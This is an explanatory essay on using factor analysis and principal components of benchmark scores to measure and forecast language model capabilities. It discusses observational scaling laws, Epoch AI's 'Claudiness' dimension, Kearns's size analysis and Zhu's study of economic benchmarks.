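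Analysts also need a rule for how many components or factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps a component if its variance exceeds 1, the variance of a single test. Horn's parallel analysis keeps a component if its variance exceeds what random data of the same size would typically produce. In the example, both rules keep only the first component, however many models take the tests. With ten tests of each kind and the same correlations, the second component would have a variance of 2.2, and Kaiser's rule would keep it even though the models' abilities are the same.

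### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. An ordinary scaling law is fitted to a single family of models, which seldom has more than five members. They wanted to use about 100 public models together, even though some developers had used compute far more efficiently than others.

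The main analysis starts with 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Less than 1% of the scores were missing, so linking sparse tests is hardly a problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each model's scores to three numbers. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explains nearly 80% of the variation, and the three together explain about 97%. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

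Within each family, these numbers rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

capability = *θ* · ln *C* + *ν*.

The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between families because some developers convert compute into capability more efficiently than others. For the first component, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within families.

A logistic curve then connects the three capabilities to the new task:

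expected score = σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*).

*S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are a model's values on the three components. The analyst estimates the weights and *α* from models that have already attempted the task. (Ruan and colleagues also let the curve's height vary between 0.8 and 1, but the best value was usually 1.) Suppose a task has a weight of 1 on the general component, 0.5 on programming and 0 on the other, with *α* at 0. A model with a general value of 1 should score 73% if its programming value is 0 and 88% if it is 2. A scale with only the general component would predict the same score in both cases.

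Prediction requires only benchmark scores, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. For readability, Ruan and colleagues express each model's predicted level as the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. A model from an inefficient family might have used ten times as much compute as Llama 2 7B and still be rated equal to it.

They tested the method on tasks that other researchers had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They normally fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) and predicted the other 30. Many of the 47 already had nearly perfect scores on the two arithmetic tasks, which would have made prediction too easy, so for those tasks they cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks that define capability.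 The predictions were accurate, and much better than those from training compute alone. The models used for fitting often scored only slightly above chance. That was enough to locate the steep part of the curve, though it would not have been if they had all scored exactly at chance.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas still predicted the emergent tasks well. This is stronger evidence than the original split gave, because nobody could have adjusted the method to suit models that did not exist yet. But the check covered only four months and ended just before the first reasoning models were released.

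There is less evidence on agents. The top 10% of models were held out on two collections of agent tasks: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were close even though the models used for fitting were clearly weaker, but these are only three results from two models. HumanEval had a large weight in the predictions for both collections, so the agent tasks may be more similar to ordinary tests than they look.

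The method can also forecast the effect of some changes in test conditions. Ruan and colleagues predicted the gains that stronger models would get on GSM8K from reasoning in writing before they answer. The benefit of written reasoning grew markedly with capability, while the benefit of combining five such answers grew much less. Testing only twelve models, chosen to keep the expected prediction error small, gave almost the same accuracy as testing all 47.

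### A second dimension called "Claudiness"

Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks were all conventional tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the more varied data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained only about half the variation. The second was borderline under parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

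The second component had large positive weights on agent benchmarks, such as 0.42 on The Agent Company and 0.35 on OSWorld, and large negative weights on two vision benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which gave the component its name. A pattern that follows developers so closely is unlikely to be pure noise, even if its variance barely passes the threshold. The analysis probably understates such patterns, because it filled each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, which hides unusual strengths.

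Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench than Ho and colleagues' one-dimensional model predicted. A forecaster who knew only their general capability would have underrated Claude for software work and overrated it for work with pictures.

Epoch AI's indices for single domains partly address this problem. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general value of 160. Its weaker results on other benchmarks bring its general value down to 155. In a May 2026 comparison, Epoch AI found that Claude models were above their general values in software engineering and below them in mathematics, though the mathematics gap may be narrowing.

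These values measure a model against other models, not against people. They also can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch AI scales both indices to its general index. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for a domain value, so an apparent strength may come from a single unusual result.

### Does model size explain the general factor?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, which gave five. In a plain factor analysis with all five, the largest accounted for 72% of the shared variation and the next for 16%. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size.

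Size is part of the explanation, but the logarithm of a model's parameter count accounted for only 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of what the tasks have in common must come from something else, such as the quality of the training data.

Kearns then built a model in which size influences several capabilities and a logistic curve connects them to scores. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three main factors that account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He attributes this to modeling size explicitly, but his version with a logistic curve and no size variable gave almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared because of the switch to a logistic curve, not the information about size.

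He also tested how well estimated capabilities predict scores on a new task. He removed one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and fitted their relationship to scores on the removed task using the lowest-scoring 80% of models. He then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the average squared error on his transformed scale.

| Basis of the prediction | Error on the top 20% |
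|---|---|
| Model size | 3.56 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Kearns's capabilities | 1.16 |

Both sets of capabilities predicted scores better than model size did on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that scores on one task carry information about others. The evidence that Kearns's method predicts better than principal components is weak. It did better on 12 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of the gap between the averages. On that task, which involves working out when somebody could have done something, even his method had an error of 5.9, compared with 0.1 on a logical deduction task, so a good average can hide very poor predictions on some tasks.

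The number of dimensions also depends on who takes the tests. People and AI models find different tasks hard, so the variant of Epoch AI's index that includes human test-takers uses four scales, which its developers labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

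However, the four scales depend on assumptions as well as on the scores. Repeated runs produced different scales until the developers assumed both that models improve steadily within a family and that certain groups of people, such as domain experts, are at least as good as others at everything. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. Four scales may describe abilities better than one, but a forecast for any single scale depends partly on these assumptions.

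### When two tests of the same question disagree

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything beyond general skill at tests. Zhu used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model in one harness, which removes many differences in test conditions. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

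Four of the twelve benchmarks counted as economic. GDPval compares models' answers to professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets tasks on a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model serves simulated customers. Only 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

In the structural test, Zhu found no separate economic factor. The first component had a variance of 9.53 out of 12, while the second had only 0.91, well below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required to retain it. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one. But so did AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises false answers, and its loading was higher than that of either τ benchmark. This makes the factor hard to interpret as a capability specific to paid work.

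Other researchers' counts of dimensions vary just as widely. Zhu cites Maimon and colleagues, who found eight factors.

| Source | Data | Rule for keeping dimensions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | The same data | BIC, which penalises extra parameters | 4 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | Share of variation explained and quality of predictions | 3 |
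| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Kaiser's rule and a threshold for variation explained | 8 |

Zhu's predictive test removed one economic benchmark at a time and summarised the other eleven. A statistical program learned from four-fifths of the configurations how that summary related to the removed benchmark, then predicted that benchmark's results for the remaining fifth. Each fifth served once as the test set.

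| Information used | Variation explained on the economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other scores | 77% |
| Three factors from the other scores | 81% |

The three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. By this test, the scores contain more than one useful dimension, although the structural test had kept only one.

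The four invented tests show how both results can be right: a dimension can be too small to pass a retention rule and still improve predictions. The second component has a variance of 0.6, so both retention rules keep only the average of the four tests. If an analyst predicts one agent test from the other three tests, the plain average of those three explains 57% of the variation. Giving the other agent test more weight than the two knowledge tests raises this to 67%.

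Zhu's gain is modest and depends on the method. It appeared with two linear methods but reversed with two decision-tree methods, which fitted the data worse. The gain was also slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, averaging 0.048. The extra dimensions therefore carry information about tests in general, and the result does not particularly support the idea of a distinct economic capability.

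The other eleven benchmarks also included some that were very similar to the held-out one. The data for predicting Terminal-Bench v2.1 included Terminal-Bench Hard, and the two τ benchmarks helped predict each other. Zhu acknowledges that removing all the economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test. In the invented example, removing the other agent test as well leaves only the two knowledge tests, and the variation explained drops from 67% to 40%.

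### Predicting a new model on an existing test

In all these experiments, the researchers already had some models' scores on the benchmark they wanted to predict. Ruan and colleagues needed weaker models' AgentBench scores before they could predict GPT-4's, and Zhu's program was trained on scores from the same benchmark that it later predicted for other configurations. Leaving a benchmark out of the pooled score is a useful check, but the forecaster still has some models' scores on that benchmark to learn from.

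There is fairly good evidence that pooled results can predict scores on a new test when it resembles the old ones and enough models have taken it. A company could run a dozen models on an in-house test and estimate how the rest would do, though some models would probably score far from their estimates. Zhu's three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval scores, yet Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored well below its own.

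These percentages also overstate how useful the predictions are for choosing between current models. Models released years apart differ on almost every task, and Epoch AI notes that this raises the correlations between benchmarks. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Suppose a pooled score explains 77% of the variation across all models, but the models a buyer is considering have only half the usual spread in pooled scores. If the prediction errors stay the same size, the pooled score explains 46% of the variation among those models.

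Artificial Analysis's six industry indices show a similar pattern. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 led all six, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the order of the models below the top tier varied by industry. A general score may be enough to identify the strongest model, but a buyer who wants a cheaper model needs results from the relevant domain.

If no model has taken a test, the test's difficulty and slope are unknown. A model with a capability of 3 would score 73% on a test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, but only 5% if the difficulty were 6. The pooled score may still predict which model will do best, but not how well it will do. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved few of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős despite its near-maximum score on FrontierMath Tier 4.

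### Predicting work that nobody has measured

Whether general capability extends to unmeasured abilities depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, which all rise because developers work on each one separately.

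The deep and contingent worlds produce much the same table of scores, with one large general component. But an ability that no developer is working on would improve along with the rest in a deep world and stay where it was in a contingent one. A pooled trend made only from abilities that developers measure and sell therefore cannot show which world we are in, no matter how closely the scores follow a straight line.

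AI's history offers examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned from ordinary web text to do many tasks that had required specialised systems. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports this view, though such training might improve performance on other tasks too.

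A direct test would check whether general capability still predicts results on a task unlike anything in the training data. Outsiders rarely know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are new to a model. Publicity may also distort the evidence, because a new benchmark gets more attention if the best models fail it. Even if gains in each area depended on developers working on that area, progress could remain broad for years as long as they kept paying for improvements in every area. The trend would then depend on their budgets and choices, and would give little reason to expect progress on work they had ignored.

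Finnveden cautioned that GPT-3's benchmarks provided little evidence about long-term planning or the ability to come up with new scientific ideas. Even perfect scores on every test of reading, arithmetic and common sense would not have shown whether GPT-3 could run a research project. Newer benchmarks cover longer tasks, but most still need a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade soon afterwards. It may take years to find out whether a scientific idea is good, and by then several generations of models will have replaced the one that produced it.

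GDPval comes closer to real work, since it gives models professional tasks and compares their finished answers. But those tasks are prepared in advance, and a job may also involve finding out what a client wants or noticing that the task is the wrong one. Zhu tests only within the leaderboard and leaves open whether the scores predict performance on naturalistic professional tasks. To find out, people would have to assess that work independently of the benchmarks and check the accuracy of any automated grader.

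The available comparisons with real work are less direct and not encouraging. The price of a freelance programming job did not predict o1's success on it, and the OpenAI data that Naam cites suggest slower progress than METR's chart shows. But neither comparison tests whether pooled scores predict outcomes across many models. A proper test would record each model's pooled score first, then give all the models the same real assignments and check whether the score predicted the results better than release date did.

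Predicting what people will achieve with a model takes more than an accurate forecast of what the model can do. In an essay that Bogaart and colleagues summarise, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho criticise predictions that automated research will quickly produce nanotechology or spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Such predictions often rely entirely on better AI, with little analysis of how hard the technology is to build. Denain and Ho propose that forecasters explicitly state which abilities they assume the AI has, then work out the engineering from there.
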